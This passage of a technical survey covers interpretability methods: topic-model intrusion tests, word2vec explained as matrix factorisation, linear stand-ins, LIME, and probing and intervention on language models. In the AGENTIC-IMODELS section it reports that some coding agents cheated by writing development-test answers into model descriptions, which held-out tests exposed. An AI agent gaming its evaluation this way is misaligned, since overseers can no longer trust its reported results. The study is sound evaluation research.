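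For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable but no less willing to deploy it. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Kaur et al. (2024) point to several other studies in which practitioners and lay users trusted such tools too much.

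### Finding the word that does not belong

Readers usually interpret a factor by naming it, so factors need a different test. A topic model is a low-rank model of text whose non-negative factors are called topics. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and each document is a mixture of topics. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether people could recognise what a topic's words had in common. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffled the six, and asked people to find the intruder. Most people who see dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow pick apple.

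The score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder. Eight people did each task, so if seven pick the apple, the score is 7/8 = 0.875. One topic from *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis", one of the topic's own words. At most one person found the real intruder, so the score was at most 0.125, below the 0.167 expected from guessing.

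A companion test covers the documents' weights. People see the start of a document and four topics, three of which have large weights in it, and pick the one that doesn't belong. The score is the average of

log(weight of the true intruder) − log(weight of the topic chosen)

Suppose the true intruder has a weight of 0.01 in the document. If four people choose it and four choose a topic with a weight of 0.20, the score is half of log(0.01/0.20), or about −1.5. The best possible score is zero.

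Chang and colleagues compared three topic models on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted unseen documents best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave the words of new articles about 4 per cent more probability than latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard model. But its topics scored worst with human readers. Across all the models, a better statistical fit was associated with lower precision, and increasing the number of topics seemed to make them less useful to people. Part of the correlated model's low score may come from the test itself, because an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot.

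Testing people is slow and expensive, so developers turned to automatic scores. The most common one, normalised pointwise mutual information, measures how often two of a topic's top words a and b occur near each other:

log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

If two words each occur in 1 per cent of short stretches of text and occur together in 0.5 per cent, their score is log 50 / log 200, or 0.74. Words that occur together only as often as chance predicts score zero. A topic's score combines the scores of all pairs of its top words.

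Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined forty papers on neural topic models and found none that had tested the topics on people. They then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least fifteen people per topic because they calculated that eight were too few. One neural model had clearly the best automatic score. People were slightly better at finding intruders in that model's topics, but they rated LDA's topics higher. Even with the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the significant differences between models did not appear in human judgments.

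One reason is that the automatic score favours rare words that nearly always occur together. Participants said they knew the words in more than 90 per cent of cases for two of the models, but in only 70 per cent for the model with the highest automatic score. A coherent topic can also fail the intrusion test if participants lack background knowledge. Only 23 per cent of people found the intruder in a topic that included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", which makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings. The best people to test a model on are therefore those who will use it. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) runs the intrusion test on a specialised collection of texts and adds a task on whether people can tell topics apart.

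### Language models as readers

*Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) cites studies in which language models take these tests in place of people, judging topics and looking for intruders. However, *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) found that language models rating summaries of themes in text agreed more with each other than with human raters. Agreement among several language models is therefore weak evidence that a person would agree with them.

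In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to make models that machines can read. A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, repeatedly rewrites a prediction model's code to make the model more accurate and readable. To measure readability, the researchers generate data from a known formula, fit the model to the data and print it as text. A language model, usually GPT-4o, then answers a question from this text alone, such as what the fitted model predicts when x₀ = 2 and the other inputs are zero. An answer passes if it is close enough to the correct number.

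Of the 200 such tests, 43 were used to score the agent during development and 157 were held out for the final evaluation. The tests cover which inputs matter, predictions for single cases, the effects of changing an input, the input needed to reach a given output, the overall structure of the model, and predictions for more complex formulas. Across all the models, readers passed 88 per cent of the held-out tests on the direction of a change, but only 27 per cent of those in which two inputs changed at once. None of the tests measures whether readers notice a bad prediction, the task on which participants in the house-price experiments did worse when they could see the coefficients.

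Some agents cheated by printing answers to the development tests in the model's description, and the held-out tests exposed this. Many other evolved models did well. The accuracy rank in the table is an average over 65 datasets, scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Model | Accuracy rank | Held-out tests passed | Predictor missing from the printed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (not evolved) | 0.16 | 17% | The whole network |
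| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | Explainable boosting machine |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | Random forest |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | Boosted trees |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 76% | None described |
| TinyDTDepth2 (a four-leaf tree) | 0.59 | 71% | None |

Ordinary linear regression passed 69 per cent of the tests, but it and the other most readable existing models had accuracy ranks of 0.60 to 0.82. HingeEBM looks almost as accurate as TabPFN and as readable as a linear model, but the text it prints is a simplified version of only part of the model it uses to predict. HingeEBM fits straight pieces to each input, then fits an explainable boosting machine to the remaining errors. It prints only the first part, with each input's pieces merged into a single slope.

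Singh and colleagues give an example in which the true effect of x₂ is 1.5x₂ above zero and 0.3x₂ below. The printed equation is

y = 1.97x₀ + 0.52x₁ + 1.54x₂ − 0.12

At x₂ = −2, with the other inputs at zero, the true value is −0.6, but the equation gives −3.2. The full model captures the bend, so a reader who trusts the equation would be wrong about both the data and the model. The printed text also has the heading "Ridge Regression", which describes neither part of HingeEBM.

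The two scores in the table partly measure different things, because accuracy is measured with the full model on real datasets and readability with the printed text on artificial data. The formulas in the artificial data are often simple enough that the hidden part matters little. SparseSignedBasisPursuit, which has no hidden predictor, shows a smaller gain but is still more accurate than linear regression and slightly more readable to GPT-4o. With GPT-5.4 as a stricter reader, HingeEBM's readability score fell to 50 per cent.

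An incomplete printout can still be useful. On a benchmark of 13 data-analysis questions, access to the evolved models raised the scores of four AI agents by 8 to 73 per cent, with GPT-4o grading the answers against analyses by human experts. A good linear summary is enough for an agent that needs only the sign and rough size of an effect, but someone who has to justify a particular loan decision needs the part of the model that produced it. Measuring the accuracy of the printed equation alone on the same real datasets would show how much the hidden part contributes. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their scores reflect what people can read, since they tested only language models.

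## Explaining word embeddings by matrix factorisation

A word embedding represents each word by a vector of a few hundred numbers, so that words with related meanings have similar vectors. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published the best-known method, word2vec, in 2013. It learns the vectors by going through billions of words of text and adjusting the numbers in small steps. Although the text contains no labels or definitions, the vectors can complete analogies. For example, king − man + woman is close to queen. Researchers can now use a low-rank approximation of a single table of word counts to predict most of what word2vec learns.

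### What word2vec trains

The usual version of word2vec gives each word two vectors, w for when it is the word in focus and c for when it is a neighbour. Training takes real pairs of words that occur close together in the text. For each real pair, it also makes k fake pairs by drawing neighbours at random, with common words drawn more often. The model estimates the probability that a pair is real as

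p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

where w·c is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Training raises p for real pairs and lowers it for fake ones. This amounts to logistic regression in which training chooses the inputs as well as the weights.

In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out the best dot products for vectors long enough that every pair of words can have any value. Suppose "ski" and "snow" occur together 40 times, and chance alone would produce 2 such pairs. With k = 5, training also meets the pair about 10 times as a fake. The best p is then 40/50 = 0.8, which requires w·c = log 4, or about 1.39. In general,

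w·c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), the score that developers use in normalised form to rate topics. The PMI of "ski" and "snow" is log 20. If the vectors could have any number of dimensions, word2vec would therefore reproduce the whole table of PMI scores, with the same constant subtracted from each.

In practice, vectors of a few hundred numbers can only approximate the table, which has about 36 billion entries for Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary of 189,533 words. Word2vec penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones, so an SVD, which weights all errors equally, does not give the best approximation under word2vec's weighting. Pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, so analysts usually replaced all negative PMI values with zero before applying an SVD.

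Those vectors differed from the ones word2vec learns. With each method at its best setting, Levy and Goldberg found that the SVD predicted human ratings of word similarity slightly better than word2vec, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.67 on one test. But it solved only 45 per cent of grammatical analogies, such as good : best :: smart : smartest, while word2vec solved 63 per cent. The table's rows, used directly with negative scores set to zero, came within a millionth of the best possible value of word2vec's objective but still solved only 47 per cent. Knowing the unrestricted optimum did not show which low-rank approximation word2vec finds, or why it works well.

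### From the loss to a target matrix

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, approximated the loss instead of its optimum. They gave each word a single vector and replaced the logarithms in the loss with the first terms of their Taylor series around zero, near where training starts. For a pair of words with dot product x, let a be the total weight of its real occurrences and b that of its fake ones. Apart from constants, the pair's loss is

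a(x²/4 − x) + b(x²/4 + x)

Completing the square turns this into

¼(a + b)(x − m)² + constant, with m = 2(a − b) / (a + b)

The approximate loss is called quartic because it contains squares of dot products, which are fourth-degree in the vectors' entries. The resulting models are called quadratic word embedding models (QWEMs).

If real and fake pairs have equal weights, the target for words i and j is

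M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are those of the words. It nearly equals the PMI for weak associations but always stays between −2 and 2.

| How often the words occur together | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| Half as often as by chance | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| As often as by chance | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 times as often | 0.41 | 0.40 |
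| 20 times as often | 3.00 | 1.81 |

The factor a + b still gives frequent pairs more weight. Karkada and colleagues remove this difference by choosing weights that make a + b the same number, g, for every pair. This may look like a drastic change, but word2vec already skips many occurrences of words such as "the", which has a similar effect. The total loss then becomes

¼ g ‖WWᵀ − M*‖² + constant

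where each row of W is a word's vector. Training has become plain matrix factorisation, and the Eckart–Young theorem gives the answer. The best vectors with d entries use the d largest eigenvalues of M*, and a word's coordinate on each factor is √λ times its entry in the corresponding eigenvector. Rotating all the vectors together changes nothing in the loss. The proof requires that none of these d eigenvalues be negative. With 10,000 words, M* had 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, far more than the 200 that the experiments needed.

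### Learning one factor at a time

The theorem gives the end of training, but Karkada and colleagues also solved for the path. If the vectors start out small and aligned with the leading eigenvectors, the factors grow independently. Let u be the size of a factor, measured by the squared singular value of W. With time in suitable units,

du/dt = u(λ − u)

A factor grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, and levels off at λ. Starting from s², it reaches about half its final size at

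t = (1/λ) ln(λ/s²)

With s² = 0.01, a factor with λ = 4 takes ln(400)/4, or about 1.5 units of time, while a factor with λ = 1 takes ln(100), or about 4.6. When the stronger factor is half grown, the weaker one has reached only 4 per cent of its final size. The loss therefore falls in steps, and the effective rank of the vectors rises by one at each step. Stopping training early has much the same effect as choosing a lower rank.

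Real training starts from random vectors. Karkada and colleagues derive that training follows the same path when these vectors start very small, because they turn towards the leading eigenvectors before they grow much. The derivation drops some terms that appear to stay small, but it still lacks a rigorous bound on them.

Researchers had already seen this staged learning in deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices without nonlinearities. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed this in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for networks of the form y = W₂W₁x. They took the SVD of the correlations between inputs and outputs and found that each factor follows the same S-shaped curve, with a learning time roughly proportional to 1/s, where s is now the factor's singular value.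 With N hidden units, training ends at the closest rank-N approximation to the correlations.

The model learns in stages because it multiplies two matrices. In a single matrix trained on the same data, all factors would approach their final values at the same relative rate. With two matrices, the gradient for each is proportional to the other, so a factor barely grows until both matrices contain some of it.

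Saxe and colleagues assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and initial weights aligned with the factors, although simulations from small random weights followed nearly the same curves. A network with a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly on one task, but they warn that this may not hold for other tasks. The word2vec analysis doesn't need these assumptions about the data, so it applies to ordinary text.

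### How closely the approximation matches word2vec

The proofs so far apply to the simplified model, and only experiments can show whether word2vec behaves the same way. Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and the simplified model on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 numbers per vector. They also factorised M* and the older tables directly. The similarity scores are correlations with human ratings.

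| | word2vec | Trained QWEM | Factorised M* | Factorised positive PMI | Factorised PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies solved | 68.0% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 50.6% | 8.4% |
| Similarity, MEN test | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.448 |
| Similarity, WordSim353 test | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.221 |

Plain PMI does badly because an SVD mostly fits rare pairs with extreme scores. Bounding the scores between −2 and 2 solves this problem without discarding the negative associations. Building and factorising M* took about ten minutes on a home graphics card, while training the models for this comparison took 12 hours.

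Two models can have equal scores and still contain different vectors, so Karkada and colleagues also compared the factors. Word2vec's factors overlapped closely with the QWEM's and less with those from positive PMI. The words closest to word2vec's first factor were names such as "jones", "scott" and "david". The second factor's words included "government" and "council", and the third's included "adjacent", "located" and "bay". Karkada and colleagues interpret these factors as biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. Word2vec's eleventh factor and the QWEM's tenth both concern war. By the hundredth factor, the nearest words ("il", "northern", "di", "worker") no longer suggest a topic, so a reader can name only some of the factors even though the whole model can be predicted from the counts.

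Further runs tested the two simplifications separately. The quartic loss hardly changed how the factors grew, but the equal weights made the steps distinct. In word2vec itself, the factors mix somewhat as they grow. The theory covers only models with one vector per word, and the experiments did not include other embedding methods such as GloVe.

### Why analogies work

Deriving the vectors from M* does not yet explain why king − man + woman should land near queen. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, attribute k multiplies the chance of two words occurring together by 1 + sₖ if they agree on it and by 1 − sₖ if they differ.

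Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write each attribute as +1 or −1, and let royalty have s = 0.6 and gender s = 1/3. Then

PMI = constant + 0.69 × (royal₁ × royal₂) + 0.35 × (female₁ × female₂)

where the subscripts refer to the two words. Leaving out the constant, this is the dot product of vectors of the form (0.83 × royal, 0.59 × female). King is (0.83, −0.59), man is (−0.83, −0.59) and woman is (−0.83, 0.59), so king − man + woman is (0.83, 0.59), which is exactly queen.

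Factorising the ratios without taking their logarithm adds a coordinate proportional to royal × female, where king and woman are −1 and man and queen are +1. In this coordinate, king − man + woman is −3, far from queen's +1. Embeddings with few dimensions may leave this coordinate out, but larger ones include it and the analogy fails. Korchinski and colleagues also found that factorising the logarithms solved more analogies than factorising the ratios on Wikipedia text.

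The model also explains why analogies between masculine and feminine words survive even if one deletes every co-occurrence of pairs such as king and queen. Eight binary attributes give 256 possible words, and a table of their associations has 65,536 entries. Only 256 of these, or 0.4 per cent, link words that differ in gender alone, and the other entries still contain the effect of gender. In tests on Wikipedia, removing the pairs directly involved in an analogy hardly reduced accuracy. The model also tolerated random noise and the loss of 85 per cent of its words.

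The analogies are exact only if attributes act independently and the embedding uses the logarithms. The target M* only approximates the logarithms, and the attributes of real words aren't fully independent. Karkada and colleagues found that the differences between related words, such as went − going, consist of a shared direction plus noise. As the number of dimensions grows, the noise increases and the predicted point moves away from the right word. The accuracy score often stays high because the competing words also move further apart, so a high score doesn't show that the geometry is exact.

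### Circles of months and trees of animals

Many concepts are not yes-or-no attributes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (ICML 2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues consider words that lie along a continuum, such as the months. They assume that the association between two months depends only on the gap between them, which is approximately true on Wikipedia. Each row of the 12-by-12 table of associations is then the previous row shifted by one place, so the table's eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves.

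If association fades smoothly with the gap, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The first two coordinates of month m are therefore proportional to cos(30° × m) and sin(30° × m), which places the months on a circle in calendar order. The next waves go through two cycles a year and bend the circle into a saddle. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. For the 48 adjoining US states, whose positions are irregular, Karkada and colleagues computed the factors numerically and found that they change gradually across the map.

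The same mathematics produces phantom waves in the principal components of shifted signals. A circle is therefore evidence that the associations between months depend on the gap between them and weaken as it grows, but not that the model contains a special mechanism for cyclic time. The shape can still be useful, because a few slow waves are enough for a weighted sum of the coordinates to recover the approximate year.

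The predictions matched embeddings of 25,000 words from Wikipedia well but not perfectly. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. The simplest version of the theory assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half are negative. It predicts the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes, but usually not their absolute size.

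The circle does not depend on the months occurring together. When Karkada and colleagues set all associations between months to zero, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in the right order. The order can be recovered from other words, since "ski" occurs more often with December and "beach" with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In their model, the eigenvalues for the seasons grow with the number of seasonal words, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months matters less as the vocabulary grows.

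Categories produce a different shape. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of categories, so that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. The further apart two words are in this tree, the less often they occur together on average. For symmetric trees in which every category has two subcategories, the paper proves that the leading factors separate the broadest branches first. In a tree of organisms, one factor separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Across many sampled trees of 15 words, the factors of real embeddings matched these predictions much better than when the words were shuffled.

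*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026) continues this work on symmetry. It obtains all its word vectors from the eigenvectors of M*, after centring, instead of training them.

### From word vectors to language models

None of these theorems covers a transformer. For language models, the evidence is that their representations have a similar geometry to word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, short prompts ending in a month, a year or a state, and recorded its activations. The months formed a circle, the years an open curve and the states a rough map. Nava and Wyart found the splitting of categories in an earlier Gemma model of similar size, in the matrix that turns its final activations into logits.

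Some features of Gemma's activations came from how it splits text into tokens. It splits numbers into single digits, so 1735 and 1835 had similar activations although they are a century apart. The largest factor for the states reflected whether a name consists of two tokens, as "New York" does, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

A resemblance also does not explain why a language model has these shapes. Kiho Park and colleagues had noticed that the direction from "animal" to "bird" is nearly perpendicular to the direction for "animal". They explained that this is useful because a model should be able to switch from bird to fish without changing whether it is talking about an animal. Nava and Wyart obtained almost the same angles from word counts alone, and conclude that the arrangement may be useful but does not arise because it is useful. Word counts are enough to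 explain the arrangement in word embeddings, but in a language model both word counts and usefulness could contribute. Training language models on text with altered statistics would test this directly. The experiment that removed the associations between months did so only for word embeddings.

Word counts cannot explain how meaning changes with context. An embedding has one vector for "bank", whether it refers to money or a river, and one for "may", which is usually a verb. The verb's use shifts this vector away from May's place on the circle of months, so Karkada and colleagues had to exclude May when computing the months' main factors. In Gemma, "May" on its own stayed out of place through all the layers, but after the words "The month of the year is", it moved towards its proper place from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of how the network does this. Nava and Wyart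 left ambiguous words out of their tests.

The table also omits word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contribute the same pairs. Predicting the next word from the previous two would require a table with three axes, which for a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a trillion entries, almost all of them empty. Each further word of context multiplies the number of entries by 10,000. Karkada and colleagues suspect that explaining language models will require a theory of how training compresses such huge, mostly empty tables, for which the Eckart–Young theorem has no simple counterpart.

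## Fitting a simple stand-in to a trained network and checking it

Word counts can predict most of what a word embedding learns, but most trained networks have no comparable statistic. To describe such a network in simple terms, an analyst can fit a linear model to its outputs, fit a linear model that predicts a concept from its activations, or reduce its activations to a few dimensions and test whether the network still works. Each method gives an interpretable result even when that result misdescribes the network, so checking the result takes more work than producing it.

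### Imitating a network over all its inputs

The simplest stand-in is a least-squares regression with the network's outputs f(x) as the target instead of the true outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, measures the fidelity of such a stand-in g with the linearity score

λ(f) = 1 − (mean of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

This is the usual R², or share of variance explained, but measured against the network's outputs instead of the true outcomes. A score of 1 means the network computes a linear function. Eshbaugh trained small networks on one artificial dataset and three real ones. The first three columns of numbers give the R² against the true outcomes.

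| Dataset | Linear model fitted to the data | Network | Stand-in | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sin x plus noise | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.784 | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.919 |
| Concrete strength | 0.594 | 0.859 | 0.582 | 0.666 |
| California house prices | 0.576 | 0.791 | 0.566 | 0.697 |

The insurance stand-in reproduces 92 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs, but it predicts costs no better than a linear model that never saw the network. For concrete, the stand-in misses a third of the variance, and that third contains nearly all of the network's advantage. (The paper's text gives the insurance stand-in an R² of 0.67 against the true costs, but that figure is the linearity score for concrete.)

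This had to happen because the network's output is the true outcome plus an error, so the best linear fit to the output is the sum of the best linear fits to the outcome and the error. If the errors have no linear trend, the stand-in is the same as an ordinary regression on the data. If the network has also learned the average outcome for every input, λ equals the linear model's R² divided by the network's. This ratio is 0.90, 0.69 and 0.73 for the real datasets, close to the measured scores. A linear stand-in for an accurate network therefore mostly describes the data. We can learn about the network itself from the stand-in when its weights differ from those of the ordinary regression, because the difference means the network makes a systematic error.

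Fidelity and accuracy can also differ for yes-or-no answers. If a network is right in 90 per cent of cases and a stand-in agrees with it in 90 per cent, the stand-in could be right in anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent.

### LIME

A linear model may fit better if it only has to cover the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the best-known method of this kind:

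1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of parts removed, and run the network on all of them.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width the analyst chooses.
4. Pick K parts with the lasso, then fit their weights by weighted least squares.

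The width σ can change the explanation. Suppose a network scores the review "not bad" at 2, "bad" at −2, and both "not" and an empty text at 0. If all four versions count equally, the best linear model gives "not" a weight of 2 and "bad" a weight of 0. As σ shrinks, the empty text counts for less, and the weights approach 4 for "not" and 2 for "bad". Both models correctly describe how the network reacts to deleted words, but neither gives "bad" the negative weight a reader would expect.

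Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's fidelity on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per prediction. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words. This was a fairly easy test, since a short list could describe these models exactly. The researchers also trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

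The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Removing patches can't reveal that a network labels every sepia-toned picture "retro". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the random copies also add noise. Repeating the procedure with new copies and reporting how well the local model fits is therefore worthwhile. Running a network thousands of times per explanation gets expensive when its owner charges for each use. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) proposes explaining a cheaper language model instead, but this adds another stand-in whose fidelity needs checking.

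### Switching between linear models

Several linear models together can approximate a curved function. If a network's only nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, every hidden unit is either on or off, and the network is exactly linear within each region of inputs that turn on the same units. A deep network can have so many of these regions that almost every input gets its own. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, merge them into a manageable number of regimes. They train a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the original, cluster the new network's on-off patterns into K regimes, and fit a linear model with a lasso penalty in each. A separate logistic regression then predicts the regime from the inputs, so a reader can see why a case belongs to its regime.

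| | Bike rentals (error) | California house prices (error) | Forest type (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear model | 203 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| REALM | 142 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| Original network | 89 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| Boosted trees | 89 | 0.461 | 0.986 |
| Regimes used | 50 | 150 | 30 |

REALM closes between 45 and 70 per cent of the gap between the single linear model and the network. Replacing each regime's linear model with the regime's average made predictions worse on all six datasets that Cheng and colleagues tried, so the linear models do contribute. But the result is long, with about 1,200 weights in the house-price model, because the lasso removed hardly any inputs. In that model, the age of the houses raises the prediction in one regime and lowers it in another. The logistic regression also predicts the house-price regimes rather poorly, with an AUC of 0.74. Using fewer regimes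 can make the model shorter and more accurate. With ten, the bike-rental error fell to 135.

Cheng and colleagues fit the linear models mainly to the true outcomes and score them against those same outcomes. That is the right test for replacing the network, but anyone using REALM to explain the network needs to know how often it matches the network's answers, including the wrong ones.

### Reading a concept from activations

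A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a concept, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. The analyst runs the network on labelled examples, records the activations at one layer and fits the probe to them. If the probe predicts well on new examples, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the concept. However, the probe may have learned much of the task from the labelled examples, and the network may not use the information about the concept at all.

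In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on random ones. On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

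*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task is unlike language. "Love" would always be a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. It seems better to design the control around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when transplanted into a run where the model answers directly. Activations from early steps help more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the control by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen, so they detected more than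 position.

### Testing whether the network uses the concept

No control task can show that a network uses the information a probe decodes. Suppose two activations, a₁ and a₂, both encode a concept, but the next layer takes only a₁ as input. A probe on a₂ is perfectly accurate, yet changing a₂ has no effect on the network's output. To test whether the network uses an activation, one has to change it and measure the effect on the output.

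In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT, an early transformer. They removed the directions the probe used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before the removal, it had done so 94 per cent of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

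| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's final prediction step depends on part of speech but not on where phrases start, although a probe can detect both. Earlier layers may still have used the phrase boundaries. In the last row, removing grammatical relations severely harms BERT's predictions, but so does removing 738 random directions out of its 768, which is why the control is needed.

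Even when a network uses a concept, a probe may point in the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to fitting without a penalty. Along each principal component of the activations, a ridge probe's weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is now the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. With 8,000 examples and a target of variance 1, chance alone typically gives an irrelevant component with standard deviation σ a covariance of about σ/√8,000. Without a penalty, its weight is then about 0.011 if σ is 1, but 1.1 if σ is 0.01. The components that vary least can therefore dominate the probe.

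Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people. They took one person's activation, replaced its component along the probe's direction with another person's, and compared the model's predicted decade of birth with the other person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 both without intervention and with the unpenalised probe, 7.1 with the best ridge (penalised) probe, and 6.4 with a direction trained on such swaps. The unpenalised probe did badly on new names, so ordinary testing would have revealed the problem here. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe was more accurate even on new sequences, yet intervening with it had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the intervention, which weakened again when the penalty was too strong.

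Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B by using a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. Only 11 to 14 per cent of the features with the largest weights in the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing 16 features that belonged to both groups flipped the model's true-or-false answer in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for features in the probe group alone and 1 per cent for random ones. Removing 54 shared features flipped the answer in 27 per cent of cases. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12 per cent against 8.5, so the probe's weights may be a better guide to which features affect the answer than the earlier figures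 suggest.

Other recent tests give similar results. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true from false premises in Minerva-7B with 77 per cent accuracy, but removing the probe's direction changed only three outputs, no more than a control did. A direction based on the network's Jacobian worked better. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes found spatial information in two models that handle both images and text. Intervening on a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL even removing 16 directions had no effect specific to spatial information.

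### Cutting activations down to a few dimensions

Projection keeps the network but restricts the activations at one layer to a few directions. The analyst records that layer's activations for a sample of inputs, stacks them as the rows of a matrix and computes its SVD. If Vₖ holds the first k right singular vectors, each activation h, written as a row, is replaced by hVₖVₖᵀ, and the rest of the network runs as usual. If the outputs hardly change, the analyst can plot and interpret these k directions, but they may not contain everything that matters. The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees only that the projection minimizes the squared error in the sample's activations for a given k. A direction that varies little can still determine an output, and other inputs may need directions that the projection removed.

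Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) show in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* how a simple stand-in can mislead. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ( [ ] { } ), with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The second attention layer does this. It gives each token a query and a key, each a vector of 32 numbers, and a token attends most to the earlier tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with its query.

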